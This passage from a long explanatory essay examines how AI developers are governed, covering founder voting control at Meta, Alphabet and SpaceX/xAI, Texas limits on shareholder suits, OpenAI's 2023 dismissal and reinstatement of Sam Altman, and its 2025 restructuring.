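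The settlement suggests that the shareholders were right about the legal risk, but it doesn't show that their proposals would have protected children. Only about 11% of votes outside Zuckerberg's control supported the 2026 proposal, so it would have failed even if every share had one vote. It would also have had little effect on Zuckerberg, who has the most power over Meta's products, because he takes a $1 salary and gets no bonus or new stock that the company could withhold.

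An earlier proposal is a better argument against founder control. In 2024, shareholders asked Meta to set child safety targets and report its progress every year. The filers estimated that most of the votes management didn't control supported the proposal. Without Zuckerberg's extra votes, it might have passed and put pressure on the board, although a company can meet a reporting target without making its product much safer.

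### Do extra votes outlive their usefulness?

Research on dual-class stock mostly measures what companies are worth to investors. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that American dual-class companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity and less when insiders had more of the votes. The evidence weakened when they tried to rule out the possibility that less valuable companies choose this structure more often.

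Later studies found that the effect depends on a company's age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) matched dual-class companies with similar companies that had a single class of stock. The dual-class companies were worth more when they went public, but on average this advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) also found that older dual-class companies fell behind in innovation and productivity. A founder's vision may be most valuable when a company is young, while being unable to replace the founder becomes more harmful over time.

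In a 2018 speech, SEC commissioner Robert Jackson compared dual-class companies whose extra votes had an expiry date with those whose extra votes could last forever. He found little difference in value two years after the companies went public, but after seven years or more, those with permanent extra votes were worth significantly less. Founders who accept an expiry date may also be better managers, so the comparison does not prove that expiry dates raise a company's value.

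The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, wants extra votes to expire within seven years of a company going public. In 2018 it asked the main American exchanges to require this of new dual-class listings, but they did not. Other proposals would end the extra votes when the founder leaves or dies, or when the founder's stake falls below a set level. Bebchuk and Kastiel have argued for letting other shareholders vote on whether to extend the extra votes.

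Google went public in 2004 and Facebook in 2012. Under a seven-year limit, Page and Brin would have lost their extra votes in 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind, and Zuckerberg would have lost his in 2019. The 2026 proposals for equal voting asked each board for a plan to phase out the extra votes, also within about seven years. Even if such a proposal passed, the founders could block the plan, because Delaware law gives Class B shareholders a separate vote on losing their special rights.

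Both boards say their structures have served shareholders well. Meta cites unnamed studies finding that companies with several classes of stock perform no worse than others. Meta and Alphabet are among the most valuable companies in the world, which supports the boards' claim. But they are exceptional cases, and an average across hundreds of companies cannot show whether Meta would be worth more without Zuckerberg in control. None of these studies measured harm to people who own no shares, which is the main concern with a dangerous AI model.

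### Would a secure founder put safety first?

A founder whom shareholders can't remove is free to give up profits for safety. An ordinary chief executive who delayed a model by six months might face a fall in the share price and then a proxy contest, while Zuckerberg would face only the fall. Alphabet similarly argues that its structure protects it from short-term pressure, though it presents the benefit as freedom to take "calculated risks", including in AI.

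Meta shows that a founder with secure control can ignore investors. In 2025 it spent about $21 billion, 18% of its costs, on Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality business, which has lost money for years. The shareholders who proposed equal voting say that investors' alarm about Meta's AI spending wiped $214 billion off its market value in October 2025. Six months later the company was still expanding its AI infrastructure. In both cases, Zuckerberg used his freedom to pursue ambitious technology, not to hold back a product because it might be dangerous.

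Google offers a better example of restraint. By 2021 it had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not release it, partly because executives worried that its mistakes would damage Google's reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared an internal emergency, called in Page and Brin, and opened its own chatbot to the public within four months. The founders' secure control may have made the earlier delay easier. But neither founder was running the company by then, and Google had a profitable search business to protect.

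Extra votes protect founders from shareholders but not from competitors. Brin had no reason to fear losing a board election, but he still saw a need to hurry. In February 2025, The New York Times reported on a memo in which he told staff working on Google's Gemini models that the "final race" to human-level AI was on and recommended working 60 hours a week.

Founder control has not kept safety commitments in place. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. In 2025 it replaced that promise with a more general commitment to responsible development. Page and Brin controlled the votes both times. DeepMind's leaders sought an independent board for years because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Page and Brin had the power to grant one, but Google ended the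 talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal.

The opposite argument is that nobody inside the company can correct a careless founder. Meta's directors can legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace them without waiting for a meeting, because Meta allows holders of a majority of the votes to act in writing. A director who wanted to stop a release over Zuckerberg's objections would have to expect to lose the seat. Zuckerberg was 41 when Meta published its 2026 proxy statement, so he could keep this power for decades.

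One vote per share would give other shareholders a way to correct Zuckerberg, but they might not use it to demand safer models. About two thirds of the votes outside his control were against even a report on AI data. These shareholders' clearest objection to Meta's AI plans has been the cost. If they could have made Meta spend less in October 2025, they would have done it only to save money, though it might also have slowed Meta's development of more powerful models.

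## SpaceX and xAI: founder control reinforced by Texas law

SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Elon Musk, its chief executive and chairman, whereas Meta's directors can legally dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, even though he could then replace them. SpaceX also uses new Texas laws that stop nearly every shareholder other than Musk from making proposals or suing on the company's behalf.

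### From benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, with the stated aim of benefiting society and the environment. Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of xAI's effect on both and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Outsiders might have learned something from such reports about how xAI handled risk, but xAI apparently never published one.

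In May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation without announcing it, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time, and a year later his lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in that case. The change probably made little practical difference to outsiders, since Musk controlled the company either way, but it ended the directors' legal duty to weigh the public's interests against profit.

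xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk controlled all three companies, so he was on both sides of each deal.

SpaceX went public four months later. It priced its shares at $135 on June 11, and trading began the next day, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The offering raised $85.7 billion, the most in history, but the public got less than 5% of the company's shares.

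### How many votes Musk has

SpaceX sold Class A stock, which has one vote per share, to the public. Musk owns most of the Class B stock, which has ten votes per share. Reports of his total voting power vary because they describe different stages of the listing.

| Musk's part of the votes | Published | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | April 2026 | Early press reports, which gave him about 42% of the equity |
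| 85.1% | May 20, 2026 | His position before the offering |
| 82.4% | June 2026 | His position after the offering, without the underwriters' optional shares |
| 82.3% | June 2026 | His position after the offering, with those shares |

The first figure comes from The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) and the second from investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). The last two appear in the final prospectus of June 12, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). SpaceX later announced that the underwriters had bought all of their optional shares, so 82.3% is the final figure.

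The figure for Musk's voting power includes all Class A and Class B shares outstanding after the offering. It excludes another 350 million Class B shares that he has options to buy; exercising them would raise his voting power to about 83%. He owns roughly 46% of the shares.

### Control of the board

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last draft before the final prospectus, sets out how shareholders choose the board. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is currently five of eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three. Musk has 91.6% of the Class B stock and 82.3% of the combined vote, so he decides who fills every seat.

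The separate Class B vote would let Musk keep control of the board even after losing his majority of the overall vote. As at Meta, Class B shares generally become Class A when sold. Other people own only about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept theirs, Musk could sell all his Class A stock and nine tenths of his Class B, and still elect five of eight directors with under 4% of the company's shares. The arrangement lasts as long as any Class B share exists.

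Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B stock can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman in 2023, but SpaceX's board can't do so unless Musk agrees.

SpaceX is a controlled company, so Nasdaq does not require most of its directors to be independent. SpaceX still counts five of its eight directors as independent. One of them, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on the board of Tesla, which Musk runs. Another, Luke Nosek, co-founded PayPal with Musk.

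SpaceX uses the exemption for the committee that sets pay and recommends board candidates. Antonio Gracias, one of the committee's three members, is not independent and is also a director of two other Musk companies. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the money from the offering would repay debt held by Gracias's investment firm, Valor.

### An investor who thinks Grok is unsafe

Suppose a pension fund bought $100 million of SpaceX stock, about 741,000 shares, at the offering price and now believes that the next Grok model is too dangerous to release.

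The fund could nominate a director, and the Texas ownership threshold for proposals doesn't apply to nominations. But Class A holders have no vote on five of the seats. For the other three, the fund's candidate would get at most 17.7% of the vote, even with the support of every shareholder except Musk. The fund could also try to persuade the sitting directors to delay the model. They have the legal power to do that, but Musk could replace them if he disagreed.

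The fund might instead propose that the board set up a committee on model safety. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company require anyone making a proposal to own 3% of its voting shares, and SpaceX has adopted that rule. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so Class A and Class B shares count equally.

SpaceX had about 13.16 billion shares after the offering, so the stake comes to

0.03 × 13.16 billion × $135 ≈ $53 billion

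at the price of June 11, 2026. That is more than 500 times what the fund owns. An investor starting from nothing would have had to buy 62% of all the stock in the offering. At the share price's peak five days later, $225.64 according to National Law Review (2026), the same stake cost $89 billion.

Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach 3%, but they must hold the stock from six months before the meeting until the meeting ends. They must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% in total, so they would have to send their materials to him.

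The federal proposal rule has a far lower threshold. If the fund submitted a proposal under it, SpaceX could argue that the proposal was improper under Texas law and leave it out. Any proposal that reached a vote would lose without Musk's support.

SpaceX also requires shareholders to hold at least 3% of its shares to bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf. That is the highest threshold Texas has let listed companies set since 2025.

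Even a group with $53 billion of stock would then have to overcome the state's version of the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Shareholders have to rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. They could not win by showing that the board carelessly approved a dangerous model, though they might if they showed that it knowingly broke a state law on AI safety.

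### Suing alone

The fund could also sue for its own losses, for example if it thought SpaceX had misled investors about Grok's risks. SpaceX's bylaws direct nearly all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court in Houston. If another court refuses to send a case there, the dispute goes to arbitration, also in Houston, under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. If the courts won't enforce the arbitration clause either, the case goes to the federal court in Houston or, failing that, to a local state court.

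This order matters because federal law gives federal courts exclusive power over claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which include most claims of securities fraud. SpaceX says that shareholders can waive their right to sue in federal court and that the Business Court can hear these cases. If the courts disagree, fraud claims go to arbitration, while claims about the offering documents stay in the Business Court. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that SpaceX intended this result, and that the indirect route makes a mandatory arbitration clause look like an ordinary choice of court.

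Before going to arbitration, the fund would have to file in court, wait for SpaceX to request a transfer, and get a final, unappealable judgment refusing the transfer.

The fund would have to pursue its case alone because the bylaws ban class actions in every forum, although SpaceX can choose to combine cases. Shareholders also give up the right to a jury. If they bring more than three similar claims to arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait until the first is decided.

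A large fund could afford this. An investor with 100 shares who lost 20% of the offering price would be seeking $2,700, far less than a lawyer would charge. Class actions exist mainly for investors like this. The threat of a class action also gives companies a reason to describe their risks accurately.

These rules apply only to shareholders. SpaceX reports that it faces proposed class actions over sexualized images that people allegedly made with its AI products. People harmed by Grok can therefore sue the company as a group, even though shareholders worried about the same product can't.

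### What the board does about model safety

SpaceX planned to go public with only two board committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts and legal compliance, and the other handles pay and nominations. Neither committee's published duties mention AI. The full board oversees the company's most significant risks, but management is mainly responsible for assessing and controlling them. Audit committee members could look into model safety as a question of legal compliance. The two named members are both venture capitalists, and SpaceX had yet to name a third.

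In two well-documented cases, regulators and xAI's managers acted, and there is no public sign that any board did. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts, apologized and blamed a change to its code.

In the second, more serious case, users of X used Grok around the start of 2026 to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted the feature in stages as governments objected. In February the Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether the company had broken European privacy law. SpaceX says authorities in the United States and elsewhere are also investigating.

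SpaceX's board became responsible for Grok only with the merger in February 2026, so it can't fairly be blamed for either failure. Its later choices are better evidence. In June the company was still offering a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. In its registration statement, it warned investors that such modes carried heightened risks, including exploitative or nonconsensual imagery. The directors were legally responsible for that document, so they had at least considered the danger. It isn't public whether they debated withdrawing the modes.

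Like the founders of Meta and Alphabet, Musk is free to put safety ahead of profit. He has warned about AI for years, and in March 2023, the month he became chief executive of xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But so far he has mostly used his position to build AI faster. SpaceX planned to spend much of the money from its offering on computing infrastructure for AI.

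### Why Texas and SpaceX wanted these rules

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A few weeks earlier, a Delaware judge had struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla in a case brought by a shareholder who owned nine shares. Delaware's supreme court restored the package in December 2025, but by then Texas had rewritten its corporate law.

The Texas lawmakers behind the 2025 changes presented them as a way to attract companies. They said businesses needed predictable rules and protection from opportunistic lawsuits and activists with tiny stakes. A person with nine shares does have little to lose from an expensive case, and other shareholders pay much of the cost.

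SpaceX gives a similar reason for its rules on lawsuits, saying they will make the application of Texas law more consistent. It acknowledges that the rules may discourage lawsuits and that a small claim could cost a shareholder more than they might recover. It says limiting directors' liability will help it recruit good directors. Its only explanation for Musk's combined roles is that the board considers the current leadership structure appropriate.

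SpaceX also needed a change in federal policy, because the SEC had long discouraged companies from going public with mandatory arbitration for shareholders. In September 2025 the SEC announced that such a clause would no longer delay a listing, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer To Implement The SEC's New*. It reasoned that federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and that the SEC's job was to make sure companies disclosed them.

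### The objections

Pension officials from New York and California objected before the listing (Fortune, 2026), particularly to the 3% threshold for derivative suits. Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* quotes a coalition of such officials saying that probably "only Mr. Musk himself" could meet it. Deminor funds shareholder lawsuits, so it has a financial interest in the question. The officials may have exaggerated slightly, because several large institutions could reach 3% together, though they would have to agree to sue a company whose founder they can't remove.

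A percentage threshold is also hardest to meet at the largest companies. A 3% stake in a company worth $1 billion costs $30 million, which many funds could afford, but the same stake in SpaceX costs more than most pension funds' total assets. If lawmakers only wanted to stop people with nine shares from suing, a fixed minimum holding of a few million dollars would have been enough.

The lost lawsuits matter for oversight too, because litigation changed how Alphabet and Meta were governed when shareholder votes could not.

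The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) wrote to SpaceX on June 9, three days before trading began, objecting to the ten-vote stock and, separately, to the Class B holders' right to elect 51% of the board. The second objection is stronger. Many founders have extra votes, but most would lose control of the board if they sold nearly all their stock.

Under the bylaws, the Business Court can review an arbitrator's decision for legal errors by the same standards that apply to a court's judgment. One critic therefore went too far in telling Fortune that arbitration would eliminate appeals. But the parties must file their papers under seal as far as the law allows, so other investors might never learn what the evidence showed.

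Defenders of SpaceX can point out that it disclosed all these terms and that investors bought the stock anyway. Index funds have less choice once SpaceX joins an index they follow. The investors' consent is irrelevant to people worried about Grok, since most of them own no shares.

### Since the listing

The share price rose 67% in the first three trading sessions, then fell more than 20% by June 23. National Law Review attributes the fall partly to a backlash over governance, including the limits on lawsuits and a pay award for Musk that depends on colonizing Mars. Analysts' caution and financial pressures may explain it just as well. Investors who had bought at $135 were still well ahead, so SpaceX suffered little in the market for its rules.

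*SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) reported in July that attorneys said a court challenge to the rules was certain, and that SpaceX might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

The ban on class actions in court looks most vulnerable to legal challenge. The Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld such bans in arbitration agreements, but those rulings rest on a federal arbitration statute that doesn't cover ordinary lawsuits, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains. The 3% threshold for derivative suits is more secure, since a federal district court has already enforced a similar one at another Texas company. Nobody had challenged the threshold for shareholder proposals when SpaceX filed its registration statement in June.

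If shareholders got the class-action ban struck down, they could sue together over misleading statements about Grok. That would give SpaceX more reason to be candid about Grok's risks, but Musk would still choose the directors who decide whether to release it.

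## OpenAI in 2023: a nonprofit board dismisses the chief executive

In 2023, a majority of OpenAI's six directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time, and investors had no vote. At SpaceX, by contrast, nobody can dismiss Elon Musk as chief executive without his consent. In November 2023, four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four were leaving the board.

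### A board that chose itself

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no shareholders. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes its early bylaws. The bylaws made the directors the organization's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors. The board could remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause.

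By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. It limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

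Microsoft invested in a second company further down the structure and came to own 49% of it. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) reports that the nonprofit also controlled this company. The company's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, not to investors.

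Microsoft and Altman both presented OpenAI's governance structure as a strength. On November 10, 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference audience whether people would rather get technology from a nonprofit or from a company that one person controls (The Economist, *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*). Altman had said in June that it was important that the board could fire him.

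### How the critics got a majority

Three directors left during 2023, according to AIPressRoom, and the board did not replace them. Three of the remaining six were executives: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. To dismiss Altman, the three outsiders needed one executive's vote.

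In an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to them as a disappearing email, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

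The critics also had reason to hurry. Toner had co-written a paper that partly criticized how OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and testified that he had supported the idea at one point. If Toner had left and two of Altman's allies had joined, the critics would have had at most three of seven votes.

The early bylaws would have let the four directors act without warning the other two, Altman and Brockman. A majority of members could remove a director by written consent, without a meeting or notice. Once both men were off the board, the remaining four could dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. It isn't public whether the board used this procedure or whether these bylaws were still in force.

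### Five days in November

The board voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday, November 16, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. On Friday, OpenAI (2023) announced that he was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said had hindered the board's oversight. Murati became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as president. He resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed, SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported. An investor told Fortune (2023) that investors had heard nothing beforehand.

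Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives demanded a fuller explanation. At one meeting they said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the decision or resigned within 30 minutes. Sutskever recalled the executives arguing that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that a collapse would be consistent with the mission.

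By Sutskever's account, the directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run OpenAI. He opposed it, but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The idea had some basis in OpenAI's 2019 commitment that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a race that made safety harder to prioritize.

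Murati tried to bring Altman back, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men, Fortune (2023) reported. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Microsoft was ready to hire all the signatories.

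On November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became the third director. Altman regained a board seat in March 2024. Of the four who voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo is still a director, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

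### Legal power and practical power

The four directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. They were probably most open to challenge on the duty of care, because they had acted without a full inquiry. But hardly anyone could have sued them over it. Aprill and colleagues note that in Delaware only a charity's members can bring a derivative suit, and OpenAI's only members were its directors. Delaware's attorney general could have intervened, but investors and employees probably could not.

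Investors and employees had other ways to put pressure on the board.

| Group | Votes on the board | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None | Withhold money or computing power, and hire the staff |
| Other investors | None | Refuse to put in new money or buy employees' shares |
| Employees | Only the executives who were directors | Leave together |

Threats by hundreds of people to quit at once are usually hard to believe, because each person risks being one of the few who actually go. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. It also weakened the argument that the board could let OpenAI collapse for the sake of its mission, because the same researchers would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit would have had control over them.

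The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Aprill and colleagues think the letter would have meant more if its signers had not stood to profit. That is a fair reason to give the letter less weight, though many employees may have trusted Altman more than directors who wouldn't explain themselves. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, testified that he was not worried about losing it that weekend.

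### Microsoft's influence without a vote

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, according to WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that Sam Altman's dismissal had surprised him and that he was "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. He said he had repeatedly asked directors what Altman had done and never got a proper answer.

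Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return. Nadella denied that the company had pressured the board to restore him, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. But Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that he acknowledged helping Altman return, and TIME describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff. Even if Nadella never demanded Altman's reinstatement, the job offers put pressure on the board.

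The new board let Microsoft have a non-voting observer, who could attend meetings and hear what the directors were planning. Microsoft gave up the role in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining the partnership at the time, which was probably another reason. Microsoft lost little influence by leaving, since OpenAI still depended on its money and computing power.

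### Was the dismissal about safety?

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary of findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

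WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders, or giving Altman a chance to respond.

OpenAI did not publish the full report. The directors who commissioned it had joined the board as part of the deal to bring Altman back, so they had an interest in a result that supported his return. Still, the summary is not entirely one-sided. Taylor also told reporters that WilmerHale had concluded the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

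More evidence came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission went to trial. The jury rejected the suit in May, as Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported. By then several people involved in the dismissal had testified under oath:

- Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, and said no single event had caused the dismissal, according to CBS News. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported.
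- McCauley spoke of a "culture of lying" that had spread from Altman to other people in the company (Lopatto (2026)).
- Murati said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, as reported by Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.
- Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

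Safety does come up in this testimony. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. This account is mostly compatible with WilmerHale's, despite the apparent contradiction. The directors dismissed Altman because they had stopped trusting what he told them, not because they thought a particular product was dangerous, and some of the disputed information concerned safety reviews. Toner said in November 2023 that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the board did not act to slow OpenAI's work.

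Some of the directors' evidence was weak when they acted. Sutskever admitted that the memo's claims about the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model were secondhand. He had believed Murati and hadn't checked with the general counsel, whose opinion was in dispute. Murati's sworn testimony, apparently about the same episode, now supports part of the memo, but the board didn't have it in 2023.

### Did the structure fail, or did the board?

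On one reading, nonprofit control could not have worked at OpenAI, whoever the directors were. Altman had given an assurance that the board could fire him. The philosopher Toby Ord said of this, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad" (quoted by Ray's Curation (2023)). OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power and gave its staff a financial interest in growth. Toner and McCauley later argued that self-regulation by AI companies cannot be enforced under such profit incentives and that governments must step in.

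Other people blame the directors. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The memo named several people who might confirm its claims, but he didn't contact them and didn't recall the directors discussing it. He hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way". The board chose Murati as interim chief executive without securing her lasting support, and it gave employees no examples of what Altman had done wrong.

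Some of these mistakes were hard to avoid. If the directors had consulted widely, Altman would probably have found out and might have changed the board's membership before they could vote. Secrecy protected their majority, but it also left them no time to prepare staff or Microsoft.

Aprill and colleagues are more sympathetic to the board. In their view, if the directors doubted that Altman was serving the charity's purpose, they did their duty by acting. By this account, nonprofit control worked as designed until people with no vote overrode it.

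Murati's and Sutskever's actions are the best evidence for choosing between these readings. They knew more than almost anyone about the case against Altman, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. A fuller explanation might therefore not have been enough to keep the staff. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to save the company from destruction. But OpenAI was already close to collapse by Monday, and the board might have prevented that if it had checked its evidence and secured a committed successor before dismissing Altman on Friday.

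The directors' mistakes probably made the revolt faster and more united. But Microsoft could still have hired the staff if the board had prepared better, so the board might have lost anyway. It would help to know whether employees with little or no equity were less willing to sign the letter threatening to quit, but no such breakdown is public. No frontier AI developer's board has tried to dismiss a popular chief executive with its reasons and a successor ready.

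Despite this failure, a nonprofit board might win other disputes. Employees who would quit over Altman's dismissal might accept a two-month delay to a model, especially if some of them shared the board's concerns, but the 2023 board never tested this.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring made it harder to dismiss Altman. The new bylaws require the votes of two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026).

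## OpenAI in 2025: the terms set by two attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 instead left the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the for-profit company, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. OpenAI accepted these terms so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who owned no shares, would not object.

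### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the first plan, a PBC would have run the business while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned stock in the PBC but not controlled it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by opponents of the plan, puts the stake under discussion in January 2025 at about $30 billion. That was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

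OpenAI said it had to restructure to raise enough money, and its investors had given it a strong reason to do so quickly. The $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no cap on profits, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. But the economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, argued that a cap of 100 times the original investment did not really hold back fundraising.

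### Who opposed it

In April 2025, lawyers, AI researchers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees sent an open letter to both attorneys general. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, benefits all of humanity. The letter (Not For Private Gain, 2025) argued that building AGI is not itself the purpose. On that view, OpenAI had to show that giving up control would make AGI more likely to benefit humanity, and it was not enough to show that the plan would help the company raise money and build AGI sooner.

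A second coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, brought together more than 60 California nonprofits. It wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent organization, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit company in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

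Not For Private Gain's main demand was that the nonprofit keep its power over the business, while EyesOnOpenAI's was that people with no tie to OpenAI control the nonprofit's money. The final deal met much of the first demand and almost none of the second.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, tried to stop the restructuring in court. He dropped a first lawsuit in June 2024 and filed a similar one that August. His main obstacle was standing, the right to bring a case, because state law leaves most enforcement of a charity's purpose to the attorney general. According to Obsolete, the judge indicated that she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing. However, the trial came only after OpenAI had completed the restructuring. A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

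### Why two states could object

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so it answers to both states. California's charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies these people as "all of humanity."

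OpenAI had also promised that its assets were irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose. Control of one of the world's most valuable private companies was arguably the most important of those assets. If the directors gave it up for too little, or in a way that harmed the mission, either state could ask a court to intervene.

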